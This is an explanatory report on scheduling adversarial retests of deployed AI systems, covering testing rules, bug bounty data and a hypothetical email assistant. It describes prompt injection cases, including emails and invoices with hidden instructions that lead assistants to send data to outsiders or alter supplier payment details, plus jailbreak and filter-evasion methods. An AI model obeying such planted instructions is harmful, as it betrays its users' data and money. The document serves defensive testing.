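# How often and how to retest deployed AI systems against attackers

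## What adversarial retesting is and why a test result expires

Adversarial retesting means attacking an AI system again, with its owner's permission, some time after an earlier test. The aim is to learn whether the system, as people now use it, still follows its rules when somebody tries to make it break them. Most of the ideas come from computer security, where organisations have for decades paid specialists to break into their networks. Retesting became more pressing for AI once companies began connecting language models to mailboxes, files and payment systems, because a model that goes wrong there can do more than write something objectionable.

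A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant that reads its email and can send email itself. Before launch, specialists sent the assistant 400 hostile messages, each with a hidden instruction to email something to an outsider, and four of them worked. The company considered that tolerable and launched. Since then it has moved to a newer version of the underlying model, rewritten the assistant's instructions so that it refuses less often, loosened a filter that was blocking too many genuine invoices, and given the assistant access to a shared document store. Nobody has repeated the test, so the company's risk register still lists a result of four in 400 for a system the company no longer runs.

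The company is invented, but Microsoft has issued a public vulnerability notice, CVE-2025-32711, for this kind of attack by email.

### The system and the attacks on it

The company runs much more than a model. The model weights are the numbers that training produced, and they determine how the model responds to a given text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every exchange. Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it. Tools are functions the model can call, such as one that sends a message. Retrieved data are the emails, documents and web pages that software fetches and gives to the model while it works. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) add two components, the authority that users delegate to the system and the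 people who oversee it. They say that two deployments of the same model can differ greatly in security. The company therefore learns rather little about its assistant from a vendor's test of the bare model.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was supposed to refuse. The attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists role-play among the common methods: the user asks the model to play a character without scruples, in the hope that the character will explain what the model would not. Prompt injection puts the user in the position of victim. Somebody else plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the model acts on them. NIST's example is an email that causes a model inside a mail program to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. (NIST also recognises a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the developer's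 instructions, so the two terms overlap in the literature. The email assistant's main trouble is the indirect sort.)

A red team is the people or programs that carry out such attacks with the owner's permission. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. It criticizes AI companies for narrowing red teaming from a broad exercise in questioning assumptions to a search for flaws in models.

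Two older practices from computer security, penetration tests and bug bounties, come up often in this field. A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt by specialists to break into a computer system. For example, a bank might hire a firm for two weeks to try to reach its payroll database from its public website. NIST's *Penetration Testing*, a glossary entry, describes evaluators who mimic real attacks and mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, which reprints an official security control, lists time, resources and skills as the limits on such work. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, for instance, covers text that can reliably hijack a user's AI agent. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward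 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of the company's biological safeguards, meaning a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

A red team can use a fixed suite, a stored set of attacks that it runs unchanged against each version of a system. The company's 400 emails would be one. Or it can use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on how the target responds. If a filter stops a blunt command, for example, the attacker might reword the request as a casual favour between colleagues. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public example of adaptive attacks on an email assistant, which was a contest. The organisers built a simulated assistant, told entrants which defences it had, gave them feedback on every attempt and did not penalise failure. Over two rounds, 839 people made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct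 attacks.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the 400 launch emails pursued 20 different goals, and the four successes each achieved a different one. The rate is 1% by attempts and 20% by goals. The rate also depends on what counts as success. An attack in the contest succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to notice it, and the model called the sending tool with the right recipient and content. About 29,000 of the distinct attacks triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. Pooled over every model and difficulty level, the success rate is 14% if triggering the tool is enough and 1.4% if the attack must also evade the defences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that the rate does not measure severity, since a model that produces an unsafe paragraph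 and an agent that sends an unauthorised email each count as one success.

### Three ways a result expires

NIST observes that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the assessment may change afterwards. It may change because the system changes, because attackers learn or get better tools, or because the test becomes less able to find flaws. The usual advice is to test more often, but running the same test more often addresses only changes in the system.

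The simplest reason a test result expires is that the system changes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list new models, revised prompts, altered document collections and added tools as examples, and recommend that operators treat a model update as a security event whenever the system can reach tools or private data. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that continue to change after release, warns that additional training for one narrow task may alter what a model refuses in unrelated areas. Newer versions also don't always resist attacks better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance improved markedly from one model to the next, but most of that gain was lost after a minor update.

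A vendor may make a change without telling operators. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with one model and failed a test for safe encoding the next day, and suggests that the vendor had made such a change. That may be right, but a language model can give different answers to the same request, so chance alone could also explain a single failure.

For this kind of expiry, repetition works. The company reruns its 400 emails on the new version and looks for regressions, meaning attacks that the old version resisted and the new one does not. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple statistic for comparing version *t* with its successor:

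$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from the range of requests that matters, and *g* is the type of outcome the system chooses for it: answer, abstain, pass to a human, or authorise an action. *D* is the probability that the two versions choose differently, which testers estimate on a stored set. If 20 of the 400 emails now get a different outcome, *D* is about 5%, and those 20 are the ones to read, though some of the changes may be improvements. *D* misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same, so *RADE* pairs it with scoring of the answers themselves. *D* also includes noise, because a model that answers partly by chance will sometimes choose differently on the same request. Running the old version twice gives a rough estimate of that noise.

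The rerun still doesn't test the document store that the company has since connected, because all 400 emails reach the assistant through the inbox. *RADE* recommends running a fresh set of requests alongside the stored one at each update, and a system with a new input needs attacks that use it.

Even if the company had changed nothing, its test result would still become outdated, because attackers keep developing new methods. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against AI agents. In October, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, described research by the security company Barracuda on a campaign whose messages combined a password-protected attachment for the human reader with hidden text for the AI assistant. The hidden text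 could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. The research shows that criminals are trying these attacks, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Better attack tools can also make a test result out of date. After their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model sort the successful second-round attacks into 12 families of technique, then used those families to generate 500 new attacks. Ninety of these (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) against GPT-5.2. Neither model had been a target in the contest.

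Rerunning the launch test would reveal none of this, because the same 400 emails against the same assistant would produce roughly four successes this year and next, however much attackers had improved. The company needs new attacks, some copied from current criminal activity and some devised by a red team that adapts as it goes. It also cannot rely on the release log alone to decide when to test, because news of a new technique may arrive in a month when the developers have changed nothing.

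The third kind of decay is harder to notice because the numbers look good. Developers see which stored attacks succeed and fix the system against them. If each fix fits the stored wording more closely than the underlying weakness, the success rate on the suite falls towards zero while a fresh attacker does as well as before. For the second round of the email contest, the organisers added a blocklist that stopped attacks from the first round, along with paraphrases of them. This sensibly forced entrants to think of something new, but anyone who replayed the first-round attacks against that defence would mostly be measuring the blocklist. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword a request.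 The gap between success rates on old and new attacks can be wide. Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks and 32% of those from the contest.

Running a worn-out suite more often may make things worse, because each run shows the developers more of what it tests. Testers can instead replace attacks that the defences have come to fit, keep some attacks from the developers, and check that the suite still detects a weakness they know is present, for instance by running it on a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off. A launch result that was accurate at the time becomes outdated when attackers improve and the danger grows, but new results from a worn-out suite are already misleading when testers record them.

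### What retesting is not

Retesting differs from monitoring, which means watching live traffic for signs of attack or misuse. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, partly because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal the early attempts. But monitoring can record only attacks that someone attempts, and can raise an alarm only for those it recognises. A month without alarms may mean that nobody attacked the assistant or that attacks went unnoticed. In a retest, the testers know which attacks they sent, so they can count how many the defences missed.

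Adversarial retesting also differs from measuring what a model can do. A capability evaluation might test whether a model without safeguards can write a working program to break into a server, while a retest checks whether an outsider can get that help from the deployed system despite its safeguards. NIST separates the two in its outline of the model lifecycle, with monitoring as a later stage, but notes that a gain in capability is a reason to revisit a vulnerability assessment.

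Many software security practices also apply to retesting AI systems, including written permission, an agreed scope, records of what testers found, a new test after a change, and payment for outsiders who report flaws. But the flaws themselves are different. In SQL injection, a long-standing attack on websites, text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. The fault is repeatable and sits in particular lines of code. David C explains that a parameterised query removes it at the root, because the database then never treats the visitor's text as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection.

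A successful attack on a model is a less definite finding than a software bug. The same attack may fail on the next try, developers have no list of discrete faults to fix, and retraining that removes one failure may introduce another where nobody is looking. Majumdar and colleagues, who want AI red teams to borrow more from cybersecurity, concede that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. NIST still considers adversarial testing worthwhile, because closing off the easier attacks can make breaking a model take more effort than many attackers will put in, but it advises organisations with a lot at stake to consider other protections as well.

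## Testing intervals that rules require and the evidence behind them

Regulators and industry bodies have for years required banks, shops and government suppliers to run security tests at intervals of three months to three years, and some also require a new test after a significant change. They offer little evidence for the intervals they chose. Rules specific to AI are newer, and most of the binding ones set dates for revising documents rather than for testing systems against attacks.

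### Payment cards

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires businesses that handle payment card data to have one penetration test from inside the network and another from outside at least once every 12 months, and again after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications. PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law, and the card brands and the banks that process merchants' payments decide who must comply.

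PCI DSS also requires vulnerability scans, which search automatically for weaknesses without exploiting them, at least every three months. The Council warns that neither a scan nor a test that only tries to exploit the scan's findings can replace a penetration test. For an AI system, rerunning a stored suite of attacks is closer to a scan, and an adaptive red team is closer to a penetration test. Anyone who borrows an interval from PCI DSS should therefore check which activity it covers, since the three-month interval is for automated scans and the 12-month interval is for penetration tests, which require more skill.

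Many businesses separate the part of their network that holds card data from the rest, so that the rest falls outside the standard. Most must run a penetration test on that separation every 12 months, but service providers, which handle card data for other companies, must do so every six. The Council requires this because service providers tend to hold more data, can give an attacker a way into many other companies, and have larger networks that change more often. These are sensible reasons to test more often, and they would apply to AI systems too, but they don't explain why the interval should be six months rather than three.

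The Council lists the changes that may be significant:

- new hardware, software or networking equipment
- replacements and major upgrades of hardware or software
- changes in how card data flow or where the business stores them
- changes to the boundary of the protected environment
- changes to supporting infrastructure, such as logging
- changes to outside vendors or the services they provide

The PCI Security Standards Council's published answer, *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?*, explains that a business must evaluate each of these but may conclude that a particular change is not significant in its own environment. For the email assistant, the list would cover the new document store and probably the new model version. Whether it would cover the rewritten system prompt or the loosened filter is less clear, because the company installed nothing and moved no data when it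 made those changes. Either change could still determine whether an attack works.

Testers may be employees or outsiders, as long as they are qualified and organisationally independent. They must consider the threats and vulnerabilities of the past 12 months, which should keep a test from merely repeating the previous one, though it doesn't require them to devise new attacks. The Council says a penetration test that finds nothing usually reflects the tester's shortcomings rather than the system's strength, so an AI company that reports a retest with no findings should expect similar doubts about its testers.

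### European banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms other than the very smallest to test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. The Act leaves the kind of test fairly open, and its examples range from questionnaires to penetration tests. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though an authority may ask a firm to test more or less often.

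In a threat-led test, specialists first study who is likely to attack a particular firm and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for these tests and applies to systemically important banks and, among others, payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authority finds a test unjustified. For each test, an outside intelligence provider proposes scenarios and the firm selects at least three. One of them may depart from current threats, for instance to anticipate a method attackers don't yet use. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders don't know about it.

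A firm that uses all the time allowed needs about a year for the exercise, before it has to give the authority a plan for repairs. It has six months from the authority's notification to submit its scope. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks and the attack at least 12, and the attackers and defenders then have up to ten weeks to replay what happened. That may be tolerable for a bank's core systems, but the email assistant could go through several models in that time, and the final report would then describe a system that no longer exists.

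DORA requires central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns securities, and central counterparties, which guarantee trades, to assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy an application. It does not require a new threat-led test after a change. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, reads the Act more broadly, and its *DORA* page lists larger changes, upgrades and incidents as triggers for testing in general.

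Banks that European law classes as significant must hire outside testers for every threat-led test. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire outside testers for every third test. The method comes from the European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which the ECB has adopted for the significant banks it supervises, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported. The ECB's one-sentence explanation for the three-year norm is that these tests take a lot of resources and money, so it does not expect firms to run them too often.

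### Cloud services for the US government

FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, is changing its rules. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the new rules took effect on July 4, 2026 for new certifications under the recent 20x scheme. They will apply from January 1, 2027 to existing certifications and to new ones under the older Rev5 scheme. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation*, the part of the rules on outside assessment, extends a grace period to the first independent assessment that a provider completes after that date.

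Even the basic testing interval is unclear while FedRAMP's rules are changing. Synack, which sells penetration tests, says Rev5 requires an annual test and a reassessment after significant change. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, says the 2026 rules let the organisation decide how often to test. Synack may be describing the old rules and Elevate Consult the new ones. Official security controls often leave details blank, such as how often to do something, and FedRAMP says it historically filled in most of them itself. It now argues that this discourages companies from offering the government their ordinary commercial services.

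The law firm also mentions quarterly reports. These don't amount to quarterly testing, because a provider can file each report without anyone having attacked its service since the last one.

FedRAMP's older guidance uses NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a change in the class of certification requires a new assessment. If the class stays the same, the provider checks first whether the change is routine and recurring, then whether it is "transformative". A change that is neither is "adaptive". Each type has its own rules. When FedRAMP proposed this approach in draft, it deliberately avoided a detailed list of the changes that might count.

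A definition by effect suits AI better than the PCI DSS list in one respect, because it could include a two-line edit to a system prompt. But the provider often can't tell whether such an edit affects security until someone tests it, and a provider that wrongly assumes it doesn't will skip the test that would have shown the mistake.

### What supports these numbers

Rule-makers give mostly practical reasons for their testing intervals. The ECB cites cost. FedRAMP says the values it used to assign generally followed older standards that the defence and homeland security departments had agreed before the government adopted commercial cloud services. It does not mention penetration testing specifically, but the annual test may well have the same origin. The PCI Security Standards Council's stated objective is that businesses test often enough to keep up with new attacks. Testing every twelve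 months is the default way to meet that objective, but businesses with mature risk management may propose another.

Academic work gives little guidance on how often to test. *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing*, a 2010 paper by Rainer Böhme and Márk Félegyházi, presents an economic model of a defender who faces several possible attacks and does not know which is easiest. The defender can pay for a test that reveals a weak point before choosing what to fix. In the model, testing almost always made security spending more efficient, and a defender who had started testing did best to continue until the system was secure. This result supports testing but does not give an interval in months. The defender of a language model may also never reach that stopping point, if David C is right that nobody is likely to cure prompt injection completely.

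Rules that rely on changes alone have a weakness, because a tester who examines only what has changed since the last test would miss older flaws. *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, traced the vulnerabilities reported in the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. About 62% had been in the code since before the period began, and these had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. These lifetimes probably don't carry over to AI, because a fault in code stays there until somebody edits it, whereas a new model version can remove some weaknesses and introduce others at once.

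It would also help to know how quickly organisations repair what testers find and how often the same flaw reappears at the next test. Much of the published data comes from testing companies' reports on their own customers. Those customers chose to pay for tests, so they may well be more careful than organisations that didn't.

Much of the case for "continuous" penetration testing, or year-round testing of a system, also comes from people who sell testing or training. *Continuous Penetration Testing*, by Wright, a consultant, appears on the website of SANS, a training company, and argues from three cases. The first concerned a talking doll. Delays pushed the main test from winter to late September, when the testers found they could connect to the doll over Bluetooth without authorisation and make it speak any text they liked. The manufacturer had already committed to a production schedule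 and shipped the doll anyway. Wright bought one a year later and found the same flaw. Testing the parts as they became available might well have prevented this, but more frequent retests after September would only have found a flaw the manufacturer already knew about.

In the second case, a customer wanted to test how well its security staff could detect an intruder. The testers kept losing access. The customer's director of security operations later explained that the company had cancelled holidays, authorised overtime and had the whole team watching around the clock. Wright concludes that a longer test would have been more realistic. A secret test would have been too, and the European Commission requires secrecy because staff who know about a test are more alert than usual. In the third case, the test never took place because nobody at the customer could say when it should. A fixed annual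 date would have solved that problem at least as well as continuous testing, which Wright acknowledges will probably cost customers more.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of testing intervals, in which similar organisations test at different frequencies and researchers count the flaws that stay open or the attacks that succeed. An organisation can reasonably expect testing every six months to find some flaws sooner than testing every 12, but without such a comparison it has no evidence of how much harm the extra test prevents, or whether spending the same money on one longer annual test would do more good.

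### Rules and guidance for AI

The most specific intervals for AI come from voluntary guidance. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests that organisations retest high-risk AI agents every quarter and lower-risk ones twice a year. It also recommends extra tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Each round should include the attacks from the launch test and any that testers have developed since. Microsoft calls the schedule a reasonable starting point but cites no data for it. The guidance also promotes a Microsoft product that schedules the tests, which are mainly automated scans. The quarterly interval therefore resembles the one for scans in PCI DSS, and it is not evidence that AI systems need testing by skilled attackers four times as often as payment systems do.

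Using old and new attacks together is good advice, but Microsoft draws a doubtful conclusion from the results. It says an agent has suffered a security regression if it passed every attack at launch and fails new ones after a model update. The old version never faced the new attacks, though, and might have failed them too. Suppose the company tries 40 new attacks on its updated assistant and six succeed. If about six also succeed against the old version, the update probably did no harm and the attacks have improved. If none do, the update is a likely cause. The company can make this comparison only if it can still run the old version, which may be impossible once a vendor has retired the model.

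*AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends automated scans at every deployment and on a schedule. It also recommends red team exercises, in which people explore novel attacks on each agent's particular design. How often they do this depends on the agent's risk, with no fixed number of months between exercises. AWS, too, recommends its own testing product.

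The public rules for advanced AI mostly do not address how often to repeat attack tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models. Signatories assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. For their most capable models, they normally update a report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance when the model has not changed. The Code expects safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and a provider may need new tests to update its report, but the Code sets no separate deadline for repeating the attacks.

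California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which gives them even more discretion than PCI DSS gives a shop. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach after amendments. Neither law sets an interval for retesting safeguards against attackers.

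AI companies' first safety frameworks set triggers for measuring capabilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts better algorithms, more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, used a sixfold one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included checks about every three months for progress in fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. All three companies have since revised these documents. The original triggers made sense for finding out when a model had become able to do something dangerous, but they are little use for scheduling attacks on a deployed system's safeguards, because attackers can find a new jailbreak without any change in the model's training compute.

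The table compares the rules and guidance as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Who is bound | Interval | Change trigger | Who must test | New attacks required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS penetration tests, PCI Security Standards Council | Businesses with card data, where card brands or payment banks demand it | 12 months; six for the network separation of service providers | Significant change to infrastructure or applications | Qualified and independent staff or outsiders | Partly: testers consider the past year's threats |
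| DORA yearly tests, European Union | Financial firms except the smallest | One year for systems behind critical functions | New deployment or redeployment, for securities depositories and central counterparties | Independent staff or outsiders | No explicit duty |
| DORA threat-led tests, European Commission | Financial firms that authorities select | Three years, which an authority may change | None | Outsiders for significant banks; outsiders at least every third test for others | Yes: at least three scenarios, mostly from fresh intelligence |
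| FedRAMP | Cloud providers with FedRAMP certification | Annual under Rev5 according to Synack; up to the organisation under the 2026 rules according to Elevate Consult | A change of certification class requires a new assessment; other significant changes follow notification rules | Independent assessors | No explicit duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | 12 months for the framework; normally six for the model report | Material changes that affect the report | Providers, with outside evaluators in some cases | No fixed date for repeating attacks |
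| SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | One year for reviewing the framework | A new or substantially modified model requires a report | Developers, which describe their use of outsiders | No |
| Microsoft | Nobody | Three months for high-risk agents; six for others | Significant change, such as a model upgrade or new tool | The organisation, mostly with automated scans | Recommended, alongside old ones |
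| AWS | Nobody | Regular scans; human tests according to risk | Every deployment, for scans | Automated tools and human red teams | Recommended |

### The case for and against fixed dates

A fixed testing interval is easy to audit. PCI DSS defines "every 12 months" as at least once every 365 days, or 366 in a leap year, or on the same date each year, so an assessor can check compliance by comparing the dates on two reports. A late test is not automatically a failure if the business has a process for catching missed dates and follows it. A rule that requires testing after significant changes is easier to evade, because somebody has to decide whether a change is significant, and that person usually works for the organisation that would have to pay for the test and perhaps delay a release.

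A fixed schedule also prompts tests when nobody knows that anything has changed. The PCI Security Standards Council says internal penetration tests help businesses discover failures in their change control, because testers find systems the business didn't know it had. Similarly, an operator may not know that a vendor has altered its model. A fixed schedule also ensures that systems are tested in years when attackers' methods have changed but the systems haven't.

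The main argument against fixed test dates is that they don't depend on how quickly a system changes. Suppose the company tests its assistant every January and changes something every month. The test covers only one of the 12 versions that staff use that year. If a flaw appears at a random moment, the next annual test is six months away on average, and the next quarterly test about six weeks away. The flaw lasts longer if the test misses it. A company that never changed its assistant would have to test just as often. A known date also gives defenders time to prepare, as Wright's customer did, and encourages organisations to buy the cheapest test that an auditor will accept.

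PCI DSS and Microsoft's guidance both set a maximum interval between tests and bring the next test forward after a significant change, which is better than doing either alone. Someone still has to shorten the interval when attackers improve or the system starts handling something more valuable. Under DORA, a financial authority can ask a firm to test more often because of its risk profile. Few operators of AI systems answer to an authority with that power, so most will have to decide for themselves to test more often.

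## What bug bounties show about how discovery slows

An operator that sets its own testing schedule needs to know roughly how quickly testers run out of new flaws to find. Penetration tests offer little evidence, because each one lasts a few weeks and the customer usually keeps the results private. Bug bounties can run for years, and the platforms that host them record when each report arrived. Several research groups have used these records to study how and why discovery slows.

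### The surge after launch

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. Reports surged when a programme opened and then declined. In a typical programme, the number of new finds per week fell roughly as

$$r(t) = k\,t^{-0.4}$$

where *t* is the number of weeks since launch and *k* is the rate in the first week. By week 52 the rate is about a fifth of what it was in week one. Adding up the finds from launch to week *T* gives

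$$N(T) = \int_0^T k\,t^{-0.4}\,dt = \frac{k}{0.6}\,T^{0.6}$$

Doubling the length of a programme therefore multiplies its total finds by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The first four weeks of a year yield (4/52)^0.6 of the year's finds, or about 21%, and the last four weeks yield about 5%. (Adding up whole weeks, instead of treating time as continuous, lowers the first figure to about 18%.)

Suppose the company with the email assistant opens a bounty and receives 100 valid reports in the first year. If its programme followed this curve, about 21 would arrive in the first four weeks and five in the last four. The second year would bring about 52 more. But *T*^0.6 grows without limit as the programme continues, so the company can't use the curve to determine when its assistant has no flaws left.

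Maillart and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to each researcher finding only a limited number of bugs in a programme. A preprint of the study, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), gives the limit as about 40 in the text and about 400 in a figure caption, so neither number is safe to rely on. A limit is still plausible, because someone who knows a lot about login systems will have little left to try once they have applied what they know.

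A researcher who has taken the easy bugs also has a reason to leave. The chance of finding another falls quickly, and few organisations could raise rewards fast enough to make up for it. New programmes still have their easy bugs, and Maillart and colleagues found that they drew researchers away from older ones. They also found that the number of bugs discovered grew more than in proportion to the number of researchers taking part. Both findings favour bringing in new people over keeping the same ones for longer. Maillart and colleagues recommend that organisations running programmes concentrate effort in the period just after a major update.

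### What the curve leaves out

Maillart and colleagues also say that most of a programme's discoveries come in the initial peak. This doesn't follow from their curve, which takes about 16 weeks to reach half of the first year's discoveries. For half to come in the first four weeks, the rate would have to fall much more steeply, as about *t*^−0.73.

The difference probably comes from how they fitted the curve. They normalised the weekly counts to put large and small programmes on the same scale, then fitted the curve to each week's median. A few programmes with a very large number of bugs in their first week would add a lot to the total but hardly move the median. A single smooth curve also tends to flatten a sharp peak to fit the many quiet weeks that follow. The curve accounts for 79% of the variation in the medians, but individual programmes can differ widely from the median, and Twitter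 and VKontakte, a Russian social network, did not follow the pattern. For a programme that opens with a lot of publicity, the estimate of 21% in the first four weeks is probably too low.

Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, describe a different pattern, in which discovery stays fairly constant once the launch is over. They collected data on 212 HackerOne programmes and plotted the cumulative reports of six. Four of the six began with a burst. A new programme could receive as many as 20 valid reports a day, compared with a long-run average of 0.43. Walshe and Simpson suggest that hackers use automated tools at launch to find common flaws. After the launch, the lines on their chart look nearly straight.

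The two accounts are closer than they seem. On the earlier study's curve, the weekly rate falls by only a quarter between the end of the first year and the end of the second, which is hard to see on a cumulative chart. The crowd was also growing. Reports across all of HackerOne rose from about 400 a month in 2015 to more than 2,500 when Walshe and Simpson collected their data. If more people search each year, a programme can receive a steady flow of reports even though each hour of searching finds less.

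Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, had better data for separating these effects. HackerOne gave them records of more than 50,000 valid reports to public and private programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. They compared each programme with itself at different ages, controlling for pay and the speed of repairs, and found that each extra month of age was associated with about 0.13 fewer reports per month. A programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, a big drop given that the median programme receives four.

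The true effect of age may be larger, because many organisations add websites and apps to a programme as it gets older, which gives researchers new places to look. Sridhar and Ng could not measure these additions. But the age effect was small and statistically insignificant when they compared programmes with each other, and even their best model left about 60% of the variation in reports unexplained.

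They found no significant effect from new programmes, which seems to contradict Maillart and colleagues' earlier finding that new programmes coincided with fewer reports to existing ones. They argue that the earlier result may suffer from reverse causality, since companies may have joined HackerOne because existing programmes were receiving many reports. But that would make new programmes coincide with more reports elsewhere, which would hide the effect of competition, so it can't easily explain the decrease that Maillart and colleagues found.

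The newer result doesn't rule out competition either. Sridhar and Ng estimate that each programme launched in a month reduces the reports an existing one receives that month by 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of almost half a report per launch, or nearly five reports in a month with ten launches. Ng worked at HackerOne, whose business depends on persuading customers that a growing platform still serves them well. The finding that programmes decline with age is a little easier to trust because it is less convenient for HackerOne.

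### What a pay rise did at Google

If reports fall as a programme ages, an organisation can try paying more. Sridhar and Ng estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, which means that doubling the rewards would bring only 10% to 20% more reports. They think the true figure is somewhat higher, because they could not account for how serious each bug was.

Google provided a clearer test in July 2024, when it significantly raised the rewards in its main bounty programme for the first time since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the most sensitive group of systems, which Google calls Tier 0, more than tripled, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. It counts distinct,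 confirmed vulnerabilities instead of raw reports and excludes those from special grants and events, which leaves 957 bugs from 487 researchers. The comparison group is two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, with 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

After the increase, the main programme received about 13 more bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from about four to 22. The totals imply a rise from roughly 37 a month to 50. The overall elasticity was 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate. Regression tests for a sudden jump in July or a change in the trend gave weaker evidence, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. That isn't very surprising, because a serious bug can take months to find and there were only six months of data.

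The increase was much larger for top-tier bugs. Tier 0 bugs went from six in the 18 months before the change to 20 in the six months after it, a tenfold increase in the monthly rate. The elasticity was 7.24, although with so few bugs the confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good also nearly quadrupled, from 1.5 a month to 5.7.

Wang and colleagues then separated veterans, who had reported something before the increase, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer bugs in total than before, which is normal as people drift away, but they found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more of the exceptional reports. They seem to have moved their effort to the bugs that paid more. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them were far more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers had been. They may have come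 from other companies' programmes, but the data can't show this.

In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate bounty programme, and publicity around the move may have attracted researchers in addition to the pay rise. The main analysis treats the two programmes as one. When Wang and colleagues removed all the cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the total before the split, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in high-value bugs remained. The pay rise probably brought in more high-value bugs, but it is much less certain that it increased the total number.

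### Flaws that more than one person finds

A count of reports gives every flaw equal weight, but an organisation gains little from fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found. Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, discuss an old argument that fixing such flaws can do harm, because a published repair shows attackers where the weakness was. The argument holds only if two people rarely find the same flaw independently. If they often do, an attacker may already have found, or may soon find, a flaw that an honest researcher reports.

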